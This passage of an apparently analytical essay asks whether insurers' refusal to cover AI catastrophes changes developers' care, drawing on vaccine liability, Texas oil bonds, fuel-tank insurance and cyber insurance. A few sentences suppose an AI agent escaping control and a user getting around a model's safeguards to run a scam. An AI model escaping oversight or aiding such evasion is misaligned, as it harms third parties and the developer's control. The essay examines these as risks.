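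More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government stopped the programme because of a link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. The pandemic never came. About 4,000 people filed claims, and the government paid out roughly $90 million. Insurers had correctly expected many claims but had not foreseen the syndrome. After losing insurance, the manufacturers spent months negotiating over who would pay, and the detailed chronology in *The Swine Flu Affair* does not show any of them responding with extra safety tests.

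### The childhood vaccine shortage and the 1986 Act

The next crisis concerned the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP). Parents blamed it for seizures and brain damage, and lawsuits rose from a few a year around 1980 to 255 in 1986. Later studies mostly did not confirm that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage, but manufacturers had to defend the cases.

In 1984 two of the three American suppliers, Wyeth and Connaught, stopped selling the DTP vaccine. Connaught said it could not get liability insurance. The remaining supplier, Lederle, estimated that the claims against it came to 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems that winter, the government advised doctors to postpone booster doses for older children. The price rose from well under a dollar a dose at the start of the decade to $11.40 in 1986, and Lederle set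 aside $8 of that for liability.

It is hard to know how much of this a lack of insurance caused. Companies had been leaving the vaccine business since long before 1976, when a federal official argued that their reasons had nothing to do with liability. In the 1980s, the lawsuits and the loss of cover came at the same time. A company that expected huge claims might have left even if it could have bought insurance, because the premium would have reflected those claims.

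Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in November 1986. An injured child's family must first apply to a federal compensation programme, which doesn't require proof of fault. A tax on vaccines, now 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, pays for the awards. Families can reject the result and sue, but the law protects manufacturers from many claims, including that they should have designed a safer vaccine. The programme has paid more than $5 billion. Vaccine buyers fund this compensation in advance, whereas the swine flu law left taxpayers to pay after injuries occurred.

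In 2002 Congress again made the United States liable in place of smallpox vaccine makers, but only for negligence, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). A 2005 law later shielded the makers of Covid-19 vaccines from almost all lawsuits.

### Why these companies could walk away

Reactors were a small part of General Electric's business in 1957, and vaccines were a small part of most drug companies' sales. Either product could have cost its maker far more than it earned, so leaving made financial sense. OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing except AI, so leaving would mean closing. A $10 billion claim would be about 15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, whereas the claims against Lederle were 200 times its yearly DTP vaccine sales. Google, Microsoft and Meta have other businesses to protect, as General Electric did, but they could also pay a very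 large claim. Even Trout, who wants insurers to play a bigger role, expects major developers without cover to set up captives rather than stop.

Timing also helped the companies, because the reactors were not yet running and the swine flu vaccine had not yet been distributed, so they could avoid nearly all the liability by waiting. AI developers, by contrast, have already released their models to more than a billion people. Withdrawing the models would prevent new harm but would not cancel claims for harm already done.

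The government also badly wanted what these companies made, and few others could make it, so a threat from Merrell, the smallest of the four vaccine makers, could help push Congress to change the law. Frontier developers may have similar influence, since governments want advanced AI and only a few companies build it. Proposals for a Price-Anderson Act for AI are therefore plausible. But developers that keep selling without insurance give Congress less reason to act quickly than manufacturers that refuse to bottle a vaccine.

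A shortage of cover is more likely to stop a particular AI project than a whole company. Suppose a government asks a developer to supply, at cost, a model that runs hospital equipment during an epidemic. The developer could face thousands of claims for almost no profit, and it could refuse without hurting its main business. Its position would be much like Merrell's in 1976, and it would probably ask for the same protection.

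## Whether losing cover gives a developer reason to take more care

The vaccine makers of 1976 could wait until somebody else took on the liability, but a developer that keeps selling its models without cover has to decide how much to spend on preventing accidents. According to the standard economic model of accidents, losing cover gives the developer reason to spend more on preventing losses it could afford, because its own money is now at risk. Losing a policy of the size developers can now buy gives it almost no additional reason to spend more on preventing the largest disasters.

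### How much care an uninsured developer would take

The model comes mainly from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. A firm with assets A might cause harm H, for which it would be liable. It spends x on precautions, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)·H. The firm cannot pay out more than it has, so its own expected cost is x + p(x)·min(A, H), where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm with less money than the harm it might cause takes too little care, and the poorer it is, the less care it takes.

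Suppose an AI disaster would do $1 trillion of harm and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. A precaution costing $200 million a year would cut the chance to 1 in 2,000. This would reduce expected harm by $500 million a year, so the precaution is cost-justified, in the term used by Shavell (2000) in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*. But a developer with $100 billion to lose would save only $50 million a year in expected liability, so it would not take the precaution. It would need to have at least $400 billion to lose before the precaution paid for itself.

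The developer has even less reason to make a disaster smaller. Suppose a different precaution, also costing $200 million, left the chance at 1 in 1,000 but cut the harm from $1 trillion to $500 billion. Society would again gain $500 million a year. The developer would gain nothing, because either disaster would take its whole $100 billion. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people, arguing that once the damages would bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to keep the harm from getting worse.

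These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts more often apply negligence, under which a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing. Shavell found that negligence gives a poor firm a stronger incentive to take care, because doing so removes all of its liability. In the example, the developer could spend $200 million and owe nothing after a disaster, or skip the precaution and face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything. It would take the precaution if it had at least $200 billion at stake, half the amount needed under strict liability. This holds only if a court treats the precaution as part of reasonable care, which is doubtful for a new technology.

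### What a policy adds or takes away

Suppose the developer now has a $300 million liability policy, the most that OpenAI reportedly has, and pays a premium of $30 million a year. That premium is 10% of the limit, the top of the range that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, based on conversations with insurers. The table shows how losing this policy would change the developer's yearly incentive to take the $200 million precaution.

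| Policy the developer loses | Developer with $100 billion, which the disaster would bankrupt | Developer that could pay the full $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Flat premium, whatever care it takes | Up by $15,000 | Up by $150,000 |
| Premium that falls when it takes more care | Down by $135,000 | No change |

The top right-hand figure reflects ordinary moral hazard. With the policy, the developer would pay $999.7 billion after a disaster instead of $1 trillion. Without it, the developer would have to pay the other $300 million too, and halving a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $300 million is worth $150,000 a year.

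For the poorer developer, even that small effect mostly disappears. With cover, victims would receive the insurer's $300 million and still take everything the developer owned. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $200,000 who faces a $1 million judgment and would lose all of it with or without $500,000 of cover. The only remaining effect is that a developer that no longer pays the $30 million premium has $30 million more to lose, which adds $15,000 a year to what it gains by being careful.

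Insurance can instead encourage care if the premium depends on it. If the insurer can check that the developer has taken the precaution, it can cut the premium by $150,000, the amount by which its expected claims fall. The developer loses that discount if the insurer stops covering it. Refusal can therefore reduce care or increase it, depending on what the insurer could observe. Shavell reached the same conclusion in 1986 about a ban on liability insurance, the closest equivalent in his model to universal refusal. The Soviet Union had such a ban, apparently because officials feared that insurance would weaken deterrence.

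None of the amounts in the table would change a decision about spending $200 million. A policy priced according to care would need a limit of about $300 billion to persuade the poorer developer to spend that much, a thousand times OpenAI's reported maximum. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that private insurers could feasibly provide at most about $20 billion of cover to one company. A policy of that size would add $10 million a year to the developer's $50 million incentive, and the total would still be far short of $200 million.

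Larger policies can create serious moral hazard when they cover the whole loss. Shavell describes an electric utility worth $200 million that has to carry $1 billion of insurance against a nuclear accident costing about $1 billion. The policy protects the $200 million that the utility would otherwise have at risk, so the utility may skimp on training and inspections that its insurer cannot see. No developer has comparable cover against a $1 trillion disaster.

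Losing a $300 million policy matters more for smaller accidents. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident costing $300 million, and better testing would halve that chance. Without insurance, the testing would save the developer an average of $15 million a year in accident costs. With a flat-premium policy and no deductible, it would save the developer nothing. Refusal could therefore make the developer test more, and some of that testing might also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. This is probably the best argument that refusal improves safety, although it depends on the same precautions working for both kinds of accident.

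Under the model, developers may also have little catastrophe cover partly because they don't want it. If a developer with $100 billion bought $1 trillion of cover at a fair price, nine-tenths of its premium would pay for harm that it couldn't have paid for on its own. Shavell finds that a firm in this position won't buy insurance voluntarily unless it is risk-averse, and even then it may not. So insurers may be refusing to sell cover that developers wouldn't have bought at any realistic price.

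### Whether market value measures what a developer could lose

The answer changes if the developer has more to lose. The Associated Press reported that the stock market valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026. A developer that could lose that much could pay the full $1 trillion, so the precaution would save it $500 million a year in expected liability, and it would spend the $200 million with or without insurance.

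But a court could not collect $1.75 trillion from Anthropic, because most of that is an estimate of future profits, which a disaster could destroy. If only the company's $131 billion on hand were at stake, the precaution would be worth about $66 million a year. Victims can sometimes collect part of any remaining future profits by becoming shareholders. After its equipment started wildfires that pushed it into bankruptcy, the California utility PG&E agreed to pay victims $13.5 billion, about half of it in its own shares. Those shares were valuable because Californians still needed electricity. Shares in a disgraced AI developer might be worth much less, because its customers could switch to a competitor.

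A company's market value is a better guide to how strongly it is deterred than to how much it could pay victims, because shareholders lose money whether a court awards damages or customers leave. If a disaster would wipe out $1.4 trillion of the company's value before anyone sued, its owners already have ample reason to pay for the precaution. Insurance does little to change this incentive, since a liability policy does not compensate shareholders for a fall in the share price.

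The shares might not stay down, though. CrowdStrike's fell by about a third in the weeks after its faulty update in 2024, then recovered within months. Large companies such as Alphabet or Microsoft may also be able to keep assets away from victims by putting a risky project in a subsidiary that owns little, because courts only occasionally make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. Victims could still sue the parent for its own carelessness, but they would have to prove it.

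### When insurers reduce harm

In Shavell's model, an insurer mainly sets a price. In practice, insurers can also inspect a customer, require safety standards, pay for research and refuse claims when the customer breaks the policy's terms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* offers a framework for judging whether these measures outweigh moral hazard. The first step is to assess how far a firm's incentives to take care fall short without insurance, and the second is to assess whether insurers have the means and motive to improve them. If the firm already takes the right amount of care, insurance can only worsen its incentives.

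The framework predicts that insurers can do the most good with rare disasters that harm strangers. Customers punish a developer whose model keeps inventing facts, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix the problem. Strangers harmed by an escaped agent can't apply that pressure because they were never the developer's customers. Insurers are also more likely to work to reduce risk when they have a few large policyholders, specialize in one industry and face clear liability rules. The paper favors mutual insurers, which are owned by their policyholders, because those policyholders benefit directly when losses fall.

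A $300 million policy would probably bring some scrutiny, since people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. An insurer can also test an AI model cheaply by hiring people to attack it, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. A developer that lost its policy would lose this outside check and an independent estimate of its risk.

But the insurer has no financial incentive to prevent losses above the policy's limit. If it can lose only $300 million, it has no more reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than an equally likely accident costing $300 million. It would gain just $150,000 a year from the $200 million precaution, so it would be foolish to pay for it, or to insist on it if that meant losing the customer. It also has no financial stake in disasters the policy excludes. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance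 Work?*, existing policies almost certainly exclude nuclear and radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout acknowledges that some cyber insurers have provided lawyers who stop investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because a written report might be used as evidence of negligence. The company then learns less from the attack. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom he cites as skeptics, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that encourage safety. If they are right, losing cover would do little to raise a developer's risk of accidents.

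Trout replies that even crude pricing would restrain the industry, because a developer's premium would rise as it deployed its models more widely. This could work with very large policies, but a $30 million premium would be less than 0.05% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

Trout's employer, the AI insurer AIUC, would benefit if governments gave insurers a larger role in AI safety, although he did the research before joining and AIUC did not fund it. In his paper, he also rejects his earlier argument that developers' inability to pay is the main problem. He bases that finding on a $20 billion liability, which the richest developers could survive, and it does not apply to a $1 trillion one. Even Trout, who is optimistic about insurers, thinks they would do much to reduce catastrophic AI risk only if governments required specially designed cover. Insurers' refusal to cover this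 risk today therefore removes a possible future check on developers more than an existing one.

### How refusal could still affect a developer

A refusal could influence a developer by making it harder to operate, even if the lost policy was small. This would happen most simply if a law required developers to have insurance, as one does for nuclear reactor owners. Frontier developers face no such law, so an insurer cannot block a model's release by refusing to cover its developer.

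Lenders could also make losing cover matter to a developer. Trout warns that an AI catastrophe could freeze economic activity if insurers then excluded AI, as he says happened to construction and aviation after September 11, but he overstates the effect on construction, most of which continued. Lenders to an AI developer care most about insurance on the buildings and chips that secure their loans, which an exclusion for harm to outsiders would not affect. Corporate loan agreements often require only the insurance that similar companies customarily carry. A developer would still meet that requirement if every insurer refused to cover AI catastrophes, because no similar company would have that cover either.

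Business customers have more influence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls general liability and cyber policies practically a prerequisite for selling to large companies. A small developer that lost those policies could lose sales quickly and might accept an insurer's safety conditions to get covered again. A frontier developer is in a stronger position because it can usually show customers an ordinary policy that excludes catastrophes, and its few rivals have similar exclusions. Customers would also bargain mainly over their own losses. A bank may insist on protection in case a model corrupts its accounts, but it has little reason to demand protection for strangers who are poisoned with the model's help.

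Losing directors' and officers' insurance could change behavior more than losing a much larger corporate policy. In 2021 Boeing's directors settled a shareholder lawsuit over their oversight of the 737 MAX for $237.5 million, and insurers paid. Under Delaware law, a company generally cannot reimburse its directors for a settlement like this, which is paid to the company itself, so without insurance they would have to use their own money. Halving the risk is worth only $25,000 a year to a director who would lose her entire $50 million fortune in the AI disaster, or somewhat more if she is risk-averse. But the company pays for the $200 million precaution, so she can protect herself largely at shareholders' expense.

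This incentive would exist only if directors had no cover. Anthropic has reported rising costs for directors' insurance, which suggests that insurers are still selling it. Since 2022, Delaware has also let companies insure their directors through a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it covers. A developer with billions of dollars would probably use one before it let its board resign.

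Investors might read a refusal as a warning and sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the developer to raise money. The signal would be strongest if insurers covered one developer and turned down another after inspecting both. When insurers turn down the whole industry because losses are correlated, investors learn little about which developer is careless. Anthropic's investors had been told that its insurance might fall far short in a catastrophe, and they still valued the company at more than a trillion dollars.

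### What pulls the other way

All the figures so far assume that a court would make the developer pay. Weil doubts that this would happen under current law. In his example, OpenAI runs the standard safety tests on a model, somebody gets around its safeguards, and the model runs a huge internet scam. OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Courts deciding negligence cases tend to ask whether a driver was speeding, not whether he should have bought such a large car. They might likewise check that a developer ran the usual tests without asking whether it should have released the model at all. A precaution that goes beyond the industry's usual practice might then not reduce the developer's liability.

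Some harm is even harder to trace to a defendant. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) describes a developer that helps slower rivals catch up by publishing details of its model, which prompts the leading companies to rush. If one of those companies then causes a disaster, the victims could not realistically sue the developer that published the details. They might also struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in their country.

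Weil proposes making developers pay punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Courts could then charge for the risk while the developer could still pay. The proposal works only if such near misses are common. He calculates that punitive damages could account for harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that amount if there were ten. The Constitution is also an obstacle, because the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful. A near miss that did $1 million of harm could therefore not easily lead to a $1 billion penalty.

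Developers may also expect the government to rescue them. An expected bailout has the same effect in the model as having fewer assets, because it reduces what the owners would lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers a bailout increasingly plausible as politicians come to see AI as vital to the economy and national security. But it notes that government generosity after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill seems to have been quite limited, and that a disaster could bring a crackdown on the industry instead. Even without a bailout, a developer may benefit if taxpayers pay for the emergency response and never recover the money.

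Overconfidence would weaken the incentive further. Start-up founders tend to be more optimistic and more willing to take risks than other people. Competition can also favour overconfident companies, because the company most willing to build a dangerous system quickly may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Even a developer able to pay the full $1 trillion could turn down the precaution. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would hold it liable, the damages it expects the precaution to save fall from $500 million to $250 million a year. If it also thinks a disaster is half as likely as it really is, they fall to $125 million, which is less than the precaution costs.

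Competition may matter more than any of this. Losing 1% of its sales to a faster rival would cost Anthropic about $680 million a year in revenue at its third-quarter rate, over three times the cost of the precaution. Safety research also helps competitors who did not pay for it. A start-up that expects to run out of money if it falls behind may worry much less about a lawsuit that would probably never come. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident, and Trout thinks they would not.

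## What firms did when cover was required, withdrawn or made conditional

The best-measured case of compulsory cover is that of small Texas oil producers, which changed their behavior once the state made them prove that somebody could pay for the damage they left behind. There is less evidence on firms that lost their insurance or had to meet an insurer's conditions to keep it. No study has measured how AI developers respond, so any prediction about them depends largely on which of these firms they most resemble.

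### Texas oil and gas producers

An oil well that has stopped producing can pollute groundwater and leak methane unless its owner plugs (seals) it. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 a well, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary from NBER, an American economics research organization. Many producers in Texas could not be relied on to pay. Four in five Texas producers had yearly revenue of about $1 million or less, and when a producer went bankrupt, the state inherited its unplugged "orphan" wells.

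In 2001 Texas passed a law that made every oil and gas producer post a bond. A bonding company promises to pay the state, up to a fixed amount, if the producer does not plug its wells. It can then demand the money back from the producer, so moral hazard is a smaller problem than with liability insurance. The price of a bond still depended on risk, because bonding companies looked at each producer's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

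The rule took effect over the year from March 2002, as each producer's licence came up for renewal. The regulator assigned the renewal months, so a producer could not delay its bond by picking a later one. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore compare producers that already had bonds with similar ones that did not need them yet. The table gives the share of producers that left the industry in each year from March to February, taken from the *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*.

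| Producers by size | 2001 | 2002 (bonds required) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The largest producers left at the same rate as before, while exits among the smallest rose by more than two-thirds. Exits then fell below their earlier level, so the bond may have pushed out some firms that would soon have left anyway. Oil prices do not explain the jump, because Louisiana's producers faced the same prices and their exits did not rise in the same way.

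Small producers also cut their output by about 5% when they had to post a bond, and many sold wells. Among the smallest three-fifths of producers, about 16% of leases changed hands in the first year of the rule, compared with 9% in the years around it.

The environmental results were much larger. The number of wells abandoned by producers leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about three. Relative to the number of leases those producers had operated, the drop was 65%. Violations of water-protection rules fell by a quarter across the industry and by a third among small producers. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana for comparison.

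The result for orphan wells is the most convincing, because plugging is what the bond paid for. The other results are harder to interpret. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies. His before-and-after comparison also starts when the law passed in June 2001, nine months before anyone needed a bond. Producers may have cleaned up early to get a better price, but something else could have changed that summer. Part of the improvement also came from replacing bad operators rather than reforming them, as the small producers with the worst environmental records left and larger firms with better records took over much of the production.

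The bonds were small. A producer with 100 wells needed $250,000, or $2,500 a well, which is an eighth of the cost of the cheapest typical plugging job. Texas still had nearly 8,900 wells without an established owner in 2025 (The Texas Tribune, 2025). But bonds smaller than the possible harm were still enough to change the industry, because $25,000 or $50,000 was a lot of money for the smallest firms, and some could not find a bonding company they could afford.

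Producers elsewhere have looked for a cheaper way to comply. *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (Jean, 2026) reports that Wyoming set up a state-backed bonding pool with $45 million from existing industry fees after the Biden administration proposed raising federal bonds nearly twentyfold. If a public pool accepts careless producers on the same terms as careful ones, it removes the pressure that worked in Texas.

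### Underground fuel tanks

Michigan tried both a public fund and private insurers to cover leaks from underground fuel tanks. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required gas stations and other tank owners to show that they can pay for leaks. Most need at least $1 million of cover per leak, from a private insurer or a state fund, though large oil companies can insure themselves if they pass a financial test. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana all created funds. Such funds typically charged about $100 a year for each tank, whatever its condition, and got most of their money from fuel taxes.

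By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to save its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. Private insurers charged very different prices for old and new tanks. The table gives the yearly premiums that three insurers quoted in 1997 for a site with three tanks.

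| Tanks installed | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, reinforced fiberglass | $1,350 | $825 | $1,320 |
| 1991, coated steel | $1,500 | $1,250 | $1,320 |
| 1985, bare steel with corrosion protection | $3,500 | $1,500 | $2,563 |
| 1975, bare steel without protection | Refused | $3,800 | $5,610 |

In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Yin, Kunreuther and White studied about 236,000 tanks in the three states over 14 years. After Michigan switched, its leak rate fell by more than 20% relative to the states that kept their funds. They estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. Owners had closed or replaced their worst tanks before those tanks leaked.

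The discounts worked because they were large compared with the cost of the precaution. A double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a basic one but saved its owner about $5,300 in premiums over 30 years (present value at 5% interest). By contrast, the developer with a $300 million policy in the earlier example could earn a discount of only $150,000 for a precaution costing $200 million.

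One private insurer raised premiums by 10% to 20% after a leak, which could have led Michigan's owners to hide leaks rather than prevent them. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely because Michigan inspected 30% to 40% of sites each year, buyers normally test the soil before purchasing a station, and an owner who conceals a suspected leak can be fined $11,000 a day. But they have no direct count of hidden leaks. Michigan is also a single state that changed its system once, so another local change around 1995 could account for part of the result.

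Every owner in the study had to have cover both before and after the change. Michigan is therefore good evidence that pricing insurance by risk prevents accidents, but not that insured firms are safer than uninsured ones. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that a small station may be unable to pay a fine after a leak, but has to pay its premium before one happens.

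Trout cites an older case of compulsory cover. In the 1910s, American states introduced workers' compensation, which made employers liable for workplace injuries. Insurers sent inspectors into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machines, unions and regulation also changed in those decades, so this is weaker evidence than the 20% fall in Michigan. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1990 that workplace deaths would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation, but Price Fishback found in 1987 that deaths in coal mines had risen when states introduced it.

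### Moving dangerous work to firms that cannot pay

A company can also respond to liability by giving its dangerous work to a company with fewer assets. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two of its former employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that regulators fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 by then. A federal judge still fined Allied more than $13 million, because it had also been dumping Kepone in the James River.

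Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behavior across the American economy. They studied industries that exposed workers to hazards such as carcinogens, where disease may appear decades later, when the employer may no longer exist. Between 1967 and 1980, small firms formed faster in these industries than the general trend would predict. Ringleb and Wiggins attributed this to companies separating out hazardous tasks to avoid future claims.

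But they did not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger companies, as Hansmann and Kraakman point out in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*. An independent start-up might have entered a growing industry for ordinary reasons. Hansmann and Kraakman still find the evidence strong and add examples of companies that announced what they were doing. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, Shell said it planned to use independent contractors to transport crude oil, which would insulate it from liability for spills.

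Research on toxic spills partly supports this. In the published version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (2002) report that small firms were associated with more releases in states that made polluters pay even if they had been careful, but that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. The riskier work may have moved to small firms that already existed.

Oil wells also end up with firms less able to pay to plug them. Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states, including Texas, from 1992 to 2023. Low-value wells tended to pass to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than wells that had not been sold, NBER reports. Some of these sales make economic sense, since a small company with low costs can keep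 an old well running for longer. But Texas required bonds for most of the period, and large firms still sold their old wells.

In 1998, a Supreme Court decision made parent companies harder to sue for their subsidiaries' pollution. Its effects are the clearest evidence that this kind of protection reduces care. Akey and Appel (2018) found that the affected subsidiaries then increased their toxic emissions by about 10%, mainly because they invested less in pollution control. The published version reports an increase of 5% to 9%.

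Some firms respond to liability risk by expanding. Gormley and Matsa (2011), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, found that companies facing claims over newly identified carcinogens tended to buy large, unrelated businesses, especially if their finances were weak. Their share prices fell when they announced the purchases. Managers seem to have been protecting their own jobs and shareholdings by making the company less likely to go bankrupt. The purchases also unintentionally left more assets for victims to claim.

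A frontier developer could not easily copy Allied Chemical, because handing its best model to a company worth $32 would mean giving up control of its main product. It could more easily license the model to small firms and let them run the riskiest applications. If a court blamed the small firm for an accident, the victims might collect very little.

### Ships that lost their cover

Most large tankers get their liability insurance from mutual insurers called protection and indemnity clubs, which rely heavily on European reinsurers. In July 2012 European Union sanctions barred these insurers from covering ships that carried Iranian oil. The voyage was no more dangerous than it had been in June, so greater physical danger can't explain any change in what shipowners did.

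Governments that wanted the oil found substitutes for the insurance quickly. Japan passed a law letting the state guarantee up to $7.6 billion for each tanker bound for its ports. State-owned insurers in India offered about $50 million of liability cover, a twentieth of the $1 billion that the clubs normally provide for oil pollution. South Korea stopped buying for about two months, then resumed, using Iranian tankers with Iranian insurance.

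Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.5 million in 2012. The loss of European insurance explains only part of that fall, since Europe had also stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States was threatening foreign banks that paid for it. There is no sign that crews sailed more carefully without European cover. Crews of Iranian tankers often switched off the transponders that help other ships avoid them, to hide from the people enforcing sanctions. Similarly, since 2022 Western insurers have been allowed to cover Russian oil only when it is sold below a set price, and much of the trade has moved to old tankers whose insurance is hard to verify.

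The effect of insurers' withdrawal from the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 is harder to interpret, because ships were also in danger of attack. The "tanker war" of the 1980s is a rough comparison. Iran and Iraq attacked more than 400 merchant ships in the Gulf, but insurers kept selling war cover at higher prices and most of the traffic continued. Shipowners will evidently accept considerable danger if they can insure against it, which supports CSIS's view that the insurers' withdrawal mattered in 2026. But the threat may also have been worse than in the 1980s, and some owners would have kept their crews out of the strait even if insurance had been free. A better test would compare ships that found replacement cover with similar ships that did not.

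### Police departments and coal companies

American towns buy liability insurance against lawsuits over police misconduct, and some have lost it. In 2010 Maywood, California, disbanded its police department after its insurer cancelled the city's cover, and the county sheriff took over. Lincoln Heights, Ohio, did the same in 2014. Other towns changed their policing to avoid losing cover. The *Washington Post* reported in 2022 that police in St. Ann, Missouri, had stopped high-speed chases over minor offences after their insurer threatened to withdraw cover.

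*How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017), by the law professor John Rappaport, describes many interventions by insurers, including reviewing police departments' policies on the use of force and paying for training. His evidence, mostly from interviews and documents, shows that insurers can change what small departments do. But nobody seems to have measured whether towns under pressure from insurers have fewer shootings or wrongful arrests than similar towns without it.

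New York, Los Angeles and Chicago pay police claims from public funds, so no insurer can threaten to close their departments. New York has recently paid more than $100 million a year to settle misconduct lawsuits. The money generally does not come out of the police budget, which may be why the payments have not had the same effect as the insurer's letter in St. Ann. A developer that insures itself could have the same problem if the team that releases a model never has to pay for accidents the model causes.

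More than 40 insurers have restricted their cover for coal since about 2017, but there seems to be no sound study of how this affected coal companies. Adani's Carmichael mine in Australia began exporting coal at the end of 2021, although dozens of insurers had publicly refused to cover it. There is better evidence on banks. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found that coal companies whose banks adopted strict exit policies borrowed less and were more likely to close facilities. A company may find it harder to replace the bank that finances it than to replace one insurer among many.

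### Cyber insurers' demands after ransomware

In 2019 and 2020, ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) caused a huge rise in claims that cyber insurers had not expected. Many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. Insurers also began to insist on certain security measures, especially multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and endpoint detection, software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack.

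Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers did little to reduce their customers' risk over more than two decades of selling cyber cover. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data. Insurers judged customers by long questionnaires that missed important details, such as how a company had set up its encryption. Most premiums depended on revenue or industry, so a company gained little by improving its security. An insurer that looked more closely risked losing the customer to a competitor with a shorter questionnaire.

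Insurers also did not know which measures worked best, and their claims files often did not show what protection a victim had. Schwarcz and Wolff expect this problem to be worse with AI, because a victim may never learn that an attacker used an AI model, and because experts agree on little about safeguards beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, replies that the cyber market has improved. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of using a yearly questionnaire, and they get information from the big cloud companies. They have also agreed on a few measures to require, which he takes as proof that insurers can find lasting safeguards even when the technology changes quickly. He adds that claims are well under control as a share of premiums.

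This last point is about profits and is weak evidence about safety. If an insurer pays $70 million in claims and raises its premiums from $100 million to $200 million, its claims fall from 70% of premiums to 35%, even if no attacks are prevented. Insurers had roughly doubled their prices.

The security measures are better evidence. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2023 that multi-factor authentication cut an account's risk of takeover by more than 99%. But that same year, the broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' questionnaire answers with their claims and found that companies using multi-factor authentication widely were only about 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack. A company has many accounts, and an attacker needs only one way in. Microsoft profits from selling security and Marsh from selling insurance, and Marsh's figures may partly reflect other precautions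 that careful companies take.

Insurers probably got many medium-sized companies to adopt these measures sooner. It is much less clear how many attacks this prevented, because cyber insurance offers no comparison like Michigan and Illinois, where similar companies faced different insurance rules. Schwarcz and Wolff also have the better argument about frontier AI for now. Multi-factor authentication was a known remedy that insurers could ask about and sometimes check, but no comparable measure is known to prevent a model from helping with a biological attack or escaping its developer's control. An insurer that tests a model's safeguards still has to know what to require if they fail.

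### Where a frontier developer fits

| Case | Was cover compulsory? | Could the firm self-insure? | Did a substitute insurer appear? | Did behavior change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas oil producers, 2002 | Yes | Only by setting aside cash or credit | None needed | Yes. Small firms left or sold wells, and far fewer wells became orphans |
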